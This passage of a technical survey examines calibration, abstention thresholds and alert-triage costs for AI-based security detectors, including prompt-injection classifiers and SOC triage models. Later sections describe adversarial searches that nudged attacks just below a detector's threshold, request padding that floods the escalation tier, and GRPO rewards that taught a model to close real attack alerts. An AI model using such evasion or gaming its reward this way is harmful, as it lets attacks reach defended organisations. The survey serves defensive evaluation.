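| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.757 | 0.821 | 0.817 | 93.2% | 0.011 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), scaled | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.439 | 93.2% | 0.287 |

Jev ranked the texts well, with an AUROC of 0.871, but its probabilities were much too low for this collection. Its Brier score of 0.440 is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Lan and colleagues asked Jev one fixed question, and another wording might have shifted the scores.

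Jev did much better in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, where its ECE on agent decisions was 0.068. The other systems in that study ranged from 0.026 to 0.266, and several were underconfident. Kev-9B, for example, had a mean confidence of 0.47 but was right 62% of the time. Quyet-1.0-Large's ECE of 0.060 covers only the 21% of decisions for which it gave an answer.

These studies don't all compute ECE the same way, but that probably doesn't explain why Jev's ECE ranges from 0.068 to 0.541. ECE depends heavily on the task and the mix of cases.

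### Why training for calibration doesn't settle it

TypeSafe promotes Jev's probabilities as calibrated and trained the model with that aim. According to *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026), the approach uses proper scoring rules, penalties that a model can minimise only by reporting the true probability. TypeSafe hasn't published its exact method. The developers of Laya, an open decision model, say they trained it against the Brier score.

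The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a model gets the best average score by reporting the true frequency. Suppose that 70% of alerts with a certain pattern are real attacks. A model that reports 0.7 for all of them has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One that reports 1.0 has an average penalty of 0.30. Any number other than 0.7 gives a penalty above 0.21.

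But training for calibration rewards the probability that is right for the training data. If a pattern means an attack 70% of the time in that data but only 20% of the time on a particular company's network, the model will still report 0.7 there. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) also concludes, from tests on six datasets, that training for calibration can't guarantee it on other data, so a user has to validate the model on the task at hand.

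### How a low average hides bad confidence

Even a good ECE on a SOC's own data can be misleading, because it averages over cases that matter to very different degrees.

A detector can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be wrong about most attacks of one kind. Suppose it gives 1,000 verdicts at 0.95 confidence and 950 are right, so its ECE is zero. Of those verdicts, 40 involve attacks run through ordinary Windows programs, and the detector is right on only 10 of them. It is right on 940 of the other 960. An attacker who uses that method will usually get past the detector, even though it reports 95% confidence.

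In a study cited by Basciano and colleagues, Yixuan Liu tested Jev, Laya and other decision models on security decisions for AI agents and found that a low average calibration error can hide confident errors on particular groups of attacks. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early evidence on these models, reports a similar problem in tests for detecting misbehaviour by AI systems. ECE was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168. The models' average probability was higher than the share of positive cases in some benchmarks and lower in others, so pooling partly cancelled the errors.

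Rare attacks cause a different problem, because a detector can miss all of them and still have a low ECE. If 50 of 10,000 files are malicious, a program that gives every file a 0.005 probability of being malware has an ECE of zero but detects none of the malware. Computing ECE separately for malicious and benign files doesn't solve this well. If a calibrated detector gives a group of files a 0.7 probability of being malware, 30% of them should be benign, so the errors all fall in one class. Reporting the number of missed attacks and the confidence the detector gave them, as Lan and colleagues did, is more informative.

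A SOC also cares most about verdicts near the confidence level at which it acts automatically, but the test may contain few of them. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 verdicts reach 0.98, and half of those are wrong. A SOC that closes alerts at 0.98 would be relying on verdicts that are wrong half the time, yet they add only about 0.01 to the ECE (20/1,000 × 0.48). Wide bins make this worse because they group different confidence levels together. With ten equal bins, verdicts at 0.91 and 0.99 share a bin, so underconfidence at one level can cancel overconfidence at the other.

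### When attacks are rarer than in the test

Calibration depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are malicious. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half of the files are malware. A file it scores at 0.90 then has 9 to 1 odds of being malicious. On a feed where 1% of files are malicious, the prior odds are 99 times lower, so a file with the same 0.90 score has odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 0.08. This assumes that the detector scores malware and harmless files on the new feed as it did in the test.

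The prompt-injection results depend heavily on how common attacks are. Attacks were so common in that test that they made up about 84% of the texts Jev scored below 0.5. If 1% of texts were attacks and Jev's error rates stayed the same, attacks would make up less than 1% of the texts scored below 0.5, but only about 7% of those scored at 0.5 or above. Lan and colleagues warn that their pooled calibration figures apply to their mixture and not to ordinary traffic.

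Basciano and colleagues' probabilities need the same care because their corrections give malicious and benign files equal weight. A SOC where malware is rare would have to lower every probability before using it.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

All three common corrections fit a curve that converts a detector's original score into a more accurate probability. Fitting the curve requires labelled cases kept out of both the detector's development and the final test. The labels mark verdicts as right or wrong if the team wants the probability that a verdict is right, or artifacts as malicious or benign if it wants the probability that an artifact is malicious.

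Temperature scaling has one adjustable number. It converts the probability to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides by a constant $T$, and converts back:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

This $T$ is separate from the temperature setting used when a model generates text. A $T$ above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5. Lan and colleagues fitted a $T$ of 1.591 for GPT-5.5 on 1,000 labelled texts, which turns 0.95 into 0.86 and 0.05 into 0.14. The method never moves a probability across 0.5, so it doesn't change verdicts that use 0.5 as the cutoff.

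Temperature scaling raised GPT-5.5's ECE from 0.221 to 0.269, probably because about 98% of the texts it flagged were attacks, so its high scores needed to stay high. The method can't lower confidence in benign verdicts without also lowering it in malicious ones. It did make the model less confident when it missed attacks, raising the mean attack probability for those texts from 0.059 to 0.131. Log loss, which the method minimises, fell from 0.664 to 0.550. For Prompt Guard 2, scaling reduced ECE from 0.821 to 0.571, but the classifier still missed the same 39,119 attacks.

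Platt scaling adds a second number, which shifts all the scores in one direction:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Here $a$ stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and a positive $b$ raises every probability. A positive $b$ suits a detector whose scores are too low overall, as Jev's were on the prompt-injection data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, a score of 0.163 becomes 0.59. Part of such a shift would only reflect how common attacks were in the labelled set, and that part would be wrong for a feed with fewer attacks. Lan and colleagues deliberately left Jev uncorrected, so their study doesn't show how much correction would have helped. In another study, covered by *Typed Decision Models*, recalibration on held-out data cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

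Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits a series of steps that never fall as the original score rises. If 50% of the files scored around 0.6 are malicious but only 40% of an equal number scored around 0.7, the method merges the two groups and gives both 45%. It can correct uneven errors, such as scores that are too high in the middle of the range and too low at the ends. It also needs more labelled cases than the other two methods, because each step depends only on the cases near it, and a step based on a handful of files mostly reflects chance. Isotonic regression produced the largest improvement in the malware tests, reducing CLM-8B's ECE on the single question from 0.369 to 0.048.

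None of the three corrections can improve the ranking. Suppose a malicious file scores 0.30 and a benign one 0.40. A correction that never reverses the order of two scores will leave the malicious file below the benign one or, at best, level with it. Before correction, CLM-8B's single question caught few malicious files at a threshold that avoided flagging benign ones, and it would catch about as few afterwards. For three of the five single-question detectors in the table, Basciano and colleagues found no range of scores in which the detector could decide cases on its own with a 1% error rate. Better evidence, better questions or further training can change the ranking. Fitting a separate correction for each type of artifact can also change it, but only between artifacts of different types.

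A correction also goes out of date when the detector changes. Basciano and colleagues compressed CLM-8B to fit on a laptop, storing its numbers with about five bits each instead of sixteen, and kept the classifier and threshold they had already fitted. The ranking barely changed, with AUROC falling from 0.992 to 0.983. But the scores drifted towards benign, and the share of malware caught fell from 90.3% to 52.2%. Only new labelled results at the old settings could have shown this, and a SOC may not have the right ones. If analysts review only the alerts that the detector escalates, the SOC collects no labels for the alerts the detector closes, and can't check whether a confidence of 0.99 on a closed alert is still justified.

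## When should the detector decline to decide?

A detector should decline to decide when a review would cost less than the expected damage from wrongly closing the case. Where missed attacks are expensive, it should close a case only if the chance of an attack is a small fraction of 1%. Several published systems let through more errors than their designers planned, often because new cases differed from the ones used to set the threshold for review.

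A detector that decides every case can dismiss real attacks. In Canale's simulated network, the model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack. A detector that can abstain sends doubtful cases to a person or another system. This helps only if the detector can identify which cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Coverage and error

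According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often trace abstention to a 1970 paper in which Chow worked out how to balance making errors against declining to decide cases. A detector can abstain by deciding only the alerts on which its confidence is above a chosen level. Coverage is the share of cases that the detector decides itself, and selective error is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

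| Confidence required | Alerts decided | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 30% | 3 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 60% | 18 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 48 | 6% |
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 150 | 15% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage. It starts low and rises if confidence is useful. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the curve is flat at 15%, and abstaining reduces errors only because the detector decides fewer cases. *READY or Not* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. A SOC needs the curve itself, because the area averages over levels of coverage the SOC would never use.

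Selective error also mixes wrong closures with false alarms, which usually do much less harm. There are several ways to state the error even for closures alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and the detector closes 8,000 alerts, including 8 of the attacks.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of closures that are malicious (false omission rate) | 8 / 8,000 | 0.1% |
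| Share of attacks that the detector closes (miss rate) | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Share of all alerts that the detector wrongly closes | 8 / 10,000 | 0.08% |

A vendor could truthfully promise "under 1% error" for this detector on two of the three measures, although it misses one attack in twelve.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is malicious. Closing it has an expected cost of $p$ times the cost of a miss, and sending it to a reviewer costs the price of the review. Closing is cheaper when

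$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} < C_{\text{review}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $100,000, the detector should close a file without review only if the chance that it is malware is below 0.05%. A file with a 1% chance of being malware is very probably harmless, but closing it without review would cost $1,000 on average, 20 times the price of a review.

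The 0.05% limit assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they catch only 80%, a review prevents less damage and the limit rises to 0.05% / 0.8, or about 0.06%, which justifies closing slightly more cases.

A detector's probabilities are often badly calibrated, so a SOC has to check the error rate on labelled closures. If the true share of malicious closures were 0.05%, the chance of finding none among $n$ independent closures would be $0.9995^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.05%, that chance must be at most 5%:

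$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9995} \approx 5{,}990$$

The security operations centre needs about 6,000 labelled closures with no misses, or about 9,500 with one miss. At $50 a review, labelling 6,000 closures costs about $300,000, as much as three missed attacks.

Even that test checks only an average, while the cost rule applies to each case. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 closed cases each have a 0.01% chance of being malicious and the other 200 each have a 2% chance. The average is just under 0.05%, so the whole group looks safe to close. Reviewing the 200 would cost $10,000 and prevent about four misses, avoiding $400,000 in losses.

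### Labels and thresholds

The simplest way to let a detector abstain is to include "unknown" among its labels, as Choi's malware detector does. The surrounding software then has to send the "unknown" cases somewhere. Developers can't tune this design to a particular error rate, because the only control is the wording of the prompt.

A prompt can also make escalation the default. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the model that makes the final decision is told that a closed alert may get no human review. It can close an alert only if evidence positively explains the activity as benign, or if the alert shows no sign of attacker tools, reconnaissance or odd behavior. Failing to find other suspicious events is not enough by itself.

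A threshold gives the SOC more control. The SOC scores labelled cases that the detector wasn't trained on, chooses the threshold that closes the most cases at an acceptable error rate, and then tests it on further cases. Without that last test, the SOC can overestimate how many cases the detector can decide. When *Benchmarking System One Decision Models against Trained Classifiers and Language Models* (2026) chose a threshold for the decision model Kev-9B on the same general-purpose decisions used to score it, the model appeared to decide 12% of them at a 5% error rate. With a threshold fixed on other data, it decided 2%.

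A detector with two thresholds can close cases below the lower one, raise an alert above the upper one, and send those in between for review. Both thresholds come from choosing the action with the lowest expected penalty. In their prompt-injection test, Lan and colleagues used illustrative penalties of 1 for blocking a harmless text, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for a review. With these values, the detector should allow a text if the chance of an attack is below 0.5%, block it if the chance is above 50%, and otherwise send it for review. A text with a 10% chance of being an attack is probably harmless, but it still needs review because missing an attack carries 200 times the penalty of a review.

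Basciano and colleagues tested a band on Windows malware. They chose the two thresholds together on validation files, aiming for the highest coverage at a 1% error rate, with malicious and benign files weighted equally. These were the results on the test files:

| Detector | Coverage | Error among decided files |
|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, 32 narrow questions and classifier combined | 93.98% | 1.56% |
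| Classifier on CLM-8B's internal representation | 92.36% | 1.32% |
| Classifier on structured facts, no language model | 74.81% | 1.49% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, one question | 16.01% | 3.10% |
| decider-2b, one question | 4.60% | 3.63% |
| CLM-8B, Qwen3-8B and Kev-0.8B, one question each | 0% | No workable band |

Every detector that decided any files exceeded the planned 1%. The trained detectors came fairly close to it and left few files for review. Abstention barely helped the detectors that used a single question, because their scores for malware and harmless files overlapped almost everywhere.

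The classifier on CLM-8B's internal representation also scored some malware well on the benign side of the ordinary alert threshold, so these misses counted as confident decisions. When the team ranked files by their distance from that threshold and accepted the most distant first, the classifier's error rate reached 4.58%.

### A fast model that escalates to a slower one

A busy website receives too many requests for a person, or even a large language model, to examine each one. In a two-tier design, a fast model scores every request and closes most of them. A slower model or a person examines only the rest, so neither reviews an attack that the fast model has closed.

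In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested how well fast models escalate types of attack that are missing from the operator's own data. They inserted public attack texts from seven families into recorded web requests. In each test, they left one family out of all the data used for fitting, including the data used to fit the thresholds. They set each threshold based on review capacity, so that the fast model escalated 5% of benign traffic.

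Path traversal was the hardest attack family for the models trained on labelled attacks. In these attacks, an attacker uses sequences such as `../` to reach files outside a website's folder. The table shows the share of traversal attacks that each of these models escalated.

| Fast model | Traversal in the training data | Traversal left out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
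| Laya, a decision model with further training | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Classifier based on short character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

These models had learned to recognize the known attacks they were trained on, and traversal looked different. ModernBERT's result also varied from 50% to 81% across ten training runs, although every run escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the known families.

Two hosted decision models, Jev and Cloudflare's Clef, did much better without any training on the operator's data. They escalated at least 97.6% of every family. But their developers may have trained them on these public attacks, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a new kind of attack. Jev escalated all nine exploits for vulnerabilities published after its release, and Clef escalated four of five, but these exploits belonged to known classes of attack.

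A 5% budget is also generous. At ten million requests a day, it sends nearly 500,000 harmless requests to the slow tier. A 0.1% budget sends about 10,000. At that budget, Jev escalated between 82% and 97% of each family and Clef between 68% and 91%, but one ModernBERT run escalated only 6% of traversal.

The team tried escalating requests when differently worded questions gave conflicting answers. For every decision model, this caught fewer new attacks than using the score alone when both methods were allowed to escalate the same share of benign requests. Putting a cheaper filter in front of Jev also reduced detection. When a standard set of firewall rules passed only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the pair escalated 73% of 423 recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

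Escalation also depends on who receives the case. Lan and colleagues used Jev as the first stage and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, starting with the texts that Jev was least certain about. The share of attacks that got through fell to 1% only after Jev had escalated 92.55% of the texts. Jev had given low probabilities to many of the attacks it missed, so they were probably late in the escalation order.

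The system also blocked 45.84% of the harmless texts. To avoid missing attacks, the team had set GPT-5.5's threshold so low that it flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts in the data used to set the threshold. At the team's illustrative costs, the system cost 1.349 per text. Blocking every text unread would have cost about 0.118 per text, because only 11.8% were harmless. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks, so neither the costs nor the 92.55% should carry over to it. Lan and colleagues also obtained the 92.55% using the test labels, which a SOC wouldn't have when setting its threshold.

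Escalating a case to a stronger model may not help if that model makes the same mistakes as the first. *Typed Decision Models* reports that escalation recovered little in this situation.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some methods choose a threshold and give a mathematical limit on the errors that it will allow. They limit different errors, under different conditions.

| Method | Error it limits | Condition |
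|---|---|---|
| Learn Then Test | Share of closures that are malicious | The labelled cases are independent draws from the same population as later cases |
| Conformal thresholds | Share of attacks that the detector closes | A new attack is like a random draw from the same pool as the labelled attacks |
| Conformal risk control, as used for alert labels | Share of all alerts that get a wrong automatic label | A new alert is like a random draw from the same pool as the labelled alerts |

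*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* applies Learn Then Test to decision models in four steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, before looking at the labelled cases reserved for this step.
2. Count how many of those cases the first threshold closes and how many of the closures are malicious.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing so few malicious closures if the true share were exactly at the limit.
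4. If that chance is 10% or less, accept the threshold and try the next one. Otherwise stop and use the loosest accepted threshold, or close nothing if none passed.

Suppose that at most 5% of the cases the detector closes may be malicious. At the first threshold, it closes 60 cases, none of them malicious. If the true share were 5%, the chance of that would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, it closes 100 cases, two of them malicious. The observed share is only 2%, but if the true share were 5%, the chance of two or fewer would be 11.8%. This threshold fails because 100 cases aren't enough to rule out a true share above the limit.

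The study compared this method with two simpler ones on content moderation, prompt injection, unsafe agent behavior and document search. The first trusted the model's probabilities, closing everything scored below 5% to meet a 5% limit. It exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings the study could measure, once by 73 percentage points. The second chose the threshold that did best on labelled data while staying within the limit, and it exceeded the limit in 51.7%. This is roughly the expected rate because the chosen threshold tends to only just meet the limit, so chance alone can push the next sample over.

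Learn Then Test exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings, but it often approved no threshold. At a 5% limit, it approved one for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. *ThinkJev* (2026) used the method to decide when a model could answer without extended reasoning, and reported a similar result. At a 5% target, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of decisions this way and was wrong on 3.9% of them. At a 1% target, it answered none this way.

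*ThinkJev* counted groups of related decisions instead of single decisions, and needed about 300 groups without an error for the 1% target. Alerts also need to be counted in groups, because if one misconfigured server produced 4,000 of a SOC's 6,000 labelled closures, those 4,000 provide little evidence about other machines.

Conformal thresholds use the order of the scores. Suppose a SOC has scores for 999 known attacks and will accept closing 5% of attacks as benign. It sets its threshold at the 50th lowest score. If a new attack is like a random draw from the same pool, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 5%. Kisielewicz and colleagues added a matching threshold for benign requests. Their detector closes a request when its score fits only the benign group, raises an alert when it fits only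 the attacks, and escalates it when it fits both or neither.

The guarantee mostly held for known attack families and failed for new ones. ModernBERT closed 1.2% of known attacks. When the team left out the family being tested, it closed 65% of path traversal attacks and 43% of Log4Shell attacks, which target a widely used Java logging library. A new kind of attack is not a random draw from the old ones, so these failures don't reveal an error in the mathematics. But the guarantee doesn't cover new attacks, which worry a SOC most.

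A detector can also meet a limit by doing almost nothing, as Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out. Li's detector assigns ATT&CK techniques to alerts and abstains unless exactly one technique fits. The method limits the share of all alerts that get a wrong automatic label, which is

$$\text{share wrongly labelled} = \text{share labelled automatically} \times \text{error rate among those}$$

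If a detector may wrongly label at most 5% of all alerts, it can meet that limit by labeling 4% of alerts and getting every one wrong, or by labeling none. Li therefore also requires the detector to label a minimum share of alerts. If that minimum is half, the 5% limit means that at most 10% of its labels can be wrong.

Li tested the method with six language models on three intrusion-detection datasets. The measured share of wrong labels was within the limit in 90.3% of configurations, and the detectors correctly labelled 83.4% of alerts on average. The detectors chose from only four techniques, so the task was much easier than labelling real alerts.

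### CrowdStrike's thresholds on later alerts

Khanna and colleagues studied a case in which real alerts changed after the team set its threshold. They trained CrowdStrike's detector on eight weeks of alerts, set its thresholds on the next two weeks, and tested it on 42,686 alerts from the following week. The threshold for automatic closing was meant to ensure that 98% of automatically closed alerts were benign, as the SOC's analysts wanted.

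| | Two weeks used to set the threshold | Following week |
|---|---|---|
| Benign alerts that the detector could close | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Closures that were benign | 98.0% | 90.8% |
| Malicious alerts per 1,000 closures | 20 | 92 |

The detector closed a smaller share of the benign alerts and made more than four times as many errors per closure. If about 39% of that week's alerts were benign, as in the 1,000-alert sample, the detector would have closed about 11,900 alerts, including about 1,100 malicious ones.

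Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier's lower accuracy on the later alerts. There were too many alerts for chance to explain much of the drop. The version trained to return only a label had a smaller drop, but it could close far fewer alerts.

The threshold left the SOC little room to adjust because the detector's confidence was usually either very high or very low. Lowering the target to 90% precision would have let the detector close 74.6% of the benign alerts in the test week, but 133 of every 1,000 alerts it closed would have been malicious.

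Even the planned 98% is a lenient target under the cost rule. If a review costs $50, closing alerts without review when an average of 2% are malicious makes sense only if a miss costs less than $2,500. At the 9.2% measured in the test week, a miss would have to cost less than about $540. These limits could be reasonable if most malicious alerts are minor, or if other alerts would expose the same intrusion.

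### How abstention fails, and how a SOC would notice

Confident errors never reach the review queue, so its statistics omit them. A SOC can find them by reviewing a random sample of closed cases. A sample of 200 would contain about 4 malicious cases at CrowdStrike's planned error rate and about 18 at the measured rate, enough to notice within a week. That sample is too small to check a 0.05% limit, because at that rate it would contain an average of 0.1 malicious cases.

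New attacks that look familiar are harder to find by sampling. Kisielewicz and colleagues projected their results for path traversal onto a service with ten million requests a day, including 10,000 attacks from this new family. With conformal thresholds, ModernBERT would wrongly close 6,509 of the attacks, and Jev would wrongly close 248. ModernBERT's misses would make up only about 0.07% of the requests it closed, so about half of all random samples of 1,000 closed requests would contain no missed attacks.

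For such attacks, a SOC can run newly published exploits through the detector and count how many it closes. It also needs to test harmless requests of the same form. Jev escalated 37% of harmless copies in which the team had replaced the attack with an ordinary value, so part of its success on recent exploits came from the requests' unusual shape. When another tool or an incident reveals an attack, the SOC should look up the detector's earlier verdict. Several confident closures from one attack family would point to this failure even if the overall error rate looked normal.

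An attacker can also adjust a known attack until its score drops below the threshold. With up to 300 attempts per attack, an automated search got 43% of 99 attacks past Jev. The successful requests scored just under the threshold, so a growing cluster of closures there would be a warning sign. When the team ran these requests again, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. Repeating the call for borderline scores would therefore catch many of them, but it wouldn't help with Clef, which gave the same answer every time.

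The signs of flooding are a longer queue, longer waits and a falling share of real attacks among escalated cases. If the fast model escalates 5% of ordinary benign requests, about 200 such requests a second will fill a slow tier that can examine ten a second. Adding about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to harmless requests made Clef escalate 97% of them, so about ten of these padded requests a second would be enough to fill the same tier. If the software closes cases the reviewers can't reach, an attacker can use the flood to hide a real attack.

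A rise in escalations can also have an innocent cause. Jev escalated 88% of the requests to one website because a program kept sending a stray pair of brackets. Counting escalations by source would distinguish a case like this from a general rise.

Stale thresholds usually change the shares of cases that the detector closes, escalates and flags, which a SOC can track without labels. The change can look like an improvement to a SOC that watches only false alarms. When Basciano and colleagues compressed CLM-8B and kept the old threshold, false alarms fell from 1.94% to 0.22% of benign files, but the model also caught much less malware. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled cases after every change to the model or prompt would reveal this kind of drift. It would have missed CrowdStrike's drift, because the alerts had changed rather than the detector, so the SOC also needs fresh labels from recently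 closed cases.

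## What does a wrong verdict cost in alert triage?

A wrong verdict wastes a SOC analyst's time if the detector escalates something harmless, and the SOC loses a chance to stop an attack if the detector closes an alert about a real one. The number of each kind of error depends heavily on how rare attacks are. A false verdict that a vendor publishes can also disrupt organisations that never ran the detector.

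### How rare attacks fill the queue with false alarms

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 100 of them malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 of the malicious alerts and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. Analysts get 585 alarms, of which only 90 are real.

| Malicious alerts per 10,000 | Recall | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
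| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 64.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% | 0.9 on average | about 50 | 1.8% |

Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% leaves about 140 alarms, nearly two-thirds of them real. Analysts have about 445 fewer alarms to review, but the detector still misses ten malicious alerts. Catching those ten would barely change the precision, so precision measures workload much better than it measures damage.

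The last row is closer to some real queues. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC showing that about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, even the better detector raises about 55 false alarms for each true alarm.

Published tests contain far more attacks than that. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests models that search an organisation's logs before closing or escalating an alert. Of its 1,247 alerts, 225 (18%) came from an attack. The best system, the researchers' own AIDA, caught 96.9% of them. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts, so about 95% of its alarms were real. If its error rates stayed the same but only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, it would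 raise about 120 false alarms for each real one.

### When a closed alert means a lost attack

An attack often raises several alerts. If the detector wrongly closes one but another reaches an analyst, the SOC can still find the attack, though perhaps later. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites CrowdStrike's average breakout time for 2024, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others, as 48 minutes. An alert that arrives two hours after the closed one may therefore come after the attack has spread.

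The share of attack alerts that a detector closes can overstate or understate the damage. In the 1,247-alert test, all 225 attack alerts came from one recorded four-day scenario, and 220 of them came from two rules that react to failed web requests. Most of these alerts were for scans of the victim's website. Only two alerts concerned the attacker gaining administrator rights.

Five common agent designs closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. A SOC using any of them might still have noticed the scanning from the remaining alerts. But an agent that escalated all the attack alerts except the two about administrator rights would have a miss rate of only 0.9% and still hide the most serious step of the attack.

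Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches found no surrounding activity, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.

### Attacks that disappeared in Canale's simulation

Canale counted closed alerts and lost attacks separately. In the simulated company, conventional detectors turn log events into signals. A fusion step then combines signals about the same person, device or service into an alert. A language model reads the alert and up to 25 of the events behind it, and a "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert.

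An attack counts as lost if fusion detected it but the model's verdicts left it with no open alert. The main test contained 73 attacks. Fusion detected 39 and missed the other 34 before the model gave any verdict.

| Triage method | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
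| Flash-Lite with stricter limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without extra rules or tools, the two models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also lost 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The share of all attacks that reached analysts fell from 53% to 37% with Gemini 4 and to 30% with Flash-Lite. When severe signals bypassed Gemini 4, three more attacks reached analysts even though the model closed one more attack alert, so the number of closed alerts is a poor guide to how many attacks a SOC has lost.

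The losses came from models misjudging real evidence, not from invented evidence or random flips. No answer cited an event that was missing from the alert, and all 169 verdicts stayed the same when Canale repeated the triage stage at temperature zero. Local knowledge helped. Flash-Lite kept 30% of attacks when it had the tables that link people to devices and services, and 21% without them.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate. In the test, which covered a day and a half of alerts, Flash-Lite removed about 45 false alarms and missed 17 attacks. At the prices used earlier to illustrate the cost rule, $50 per review and $100,000 per missed attack, that saves about $2,250 and costs $1.7 million.

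Now suppose a SOC has 1,000 false alarms for every attack it detects. Per detected attack, removing 90% of the false alarms saves $45,000, while losing 31% to 44% of the attacks costs $31,000 to $44,000 on average. With the same error rates, this SOC would roughly break even or save some money. But those rates may not carry over to it, and a SOC with one very expensive attack a year can't rely on averages.

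### Training that taught a model to close attacks

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,208 labelled alerts from ten simulated runs. The model was trained first on example answers and then with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to the same alert and training reinforces those that score better than the others.

When the training data covered every type of attack in the test, a single GRPO run cut the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 26.9% to 15.6%, compared with 45.2% for Flash-Lite. Canale then left ten of the 26 attack types out of training and ran GRPO six times. Before GRPO, the model wrongly closed 36% of the 83 alerts from the new types and 11% of those from familiar types. Across the six runs, GRPO raised these shares to between 43% and 86% for new types and between 14% and 34% for familiar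 ones. A second pass through the example answers did better, cutting the shares to 13% for new types and 2% for familiar ones while closing the same share of false alarms.

The scoring may be to blame, though Canale couldn't test this directly. For its verdict, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, the average scores are

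$$\text{close: } (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p \qquad\qquad \text{review: } 0.5p$$

Closing therefore earns the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below 0.4. A model that learned this perfectly would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack, whereas the limit in the earlier cost example was 0.05%. The model's estimate of $p$ is probably lowest for new types of attack.

Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results, partly because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a real attack, four closing it and four sending it to review. With scores of −1 and 0.5, the average is −0.25 and every answer is 0.75 away from it. With scores of −5 and 0.5, the average is −2.25 and every answer is 2.75 away. GRPO divides each answer's difference from the average by that spread, so closing ends up at −1 and review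 at +1 in both cases, and the larger penalty has no effect on that group.

### Limiting in advance what the model may close

Canale's recommended design gives the model much less authority. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model reads the rest and can close an alert only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. The design also has a better fusion step, which spreads risk between linked people, devices and services, so one attack tends to raise alerts on several of them.

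Canale tested the design on three two-day runs with 209 attacks. The detection stage found 127 of them and raised 17.8 false alarms a day. Of those 127, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 5.8 a day and kept all 25, so analysts received 61% of the 209 attacks.

Gemini still closed 109 alerts that showed it part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. On one run, the same model kept 37% of attacks with the simpler fusion step and 67% with the better one, with 3.3 false alarms a day both times. The limits on closing alerts prevented only four missed attacks over the three runs and added 2.5 false alarms a day.

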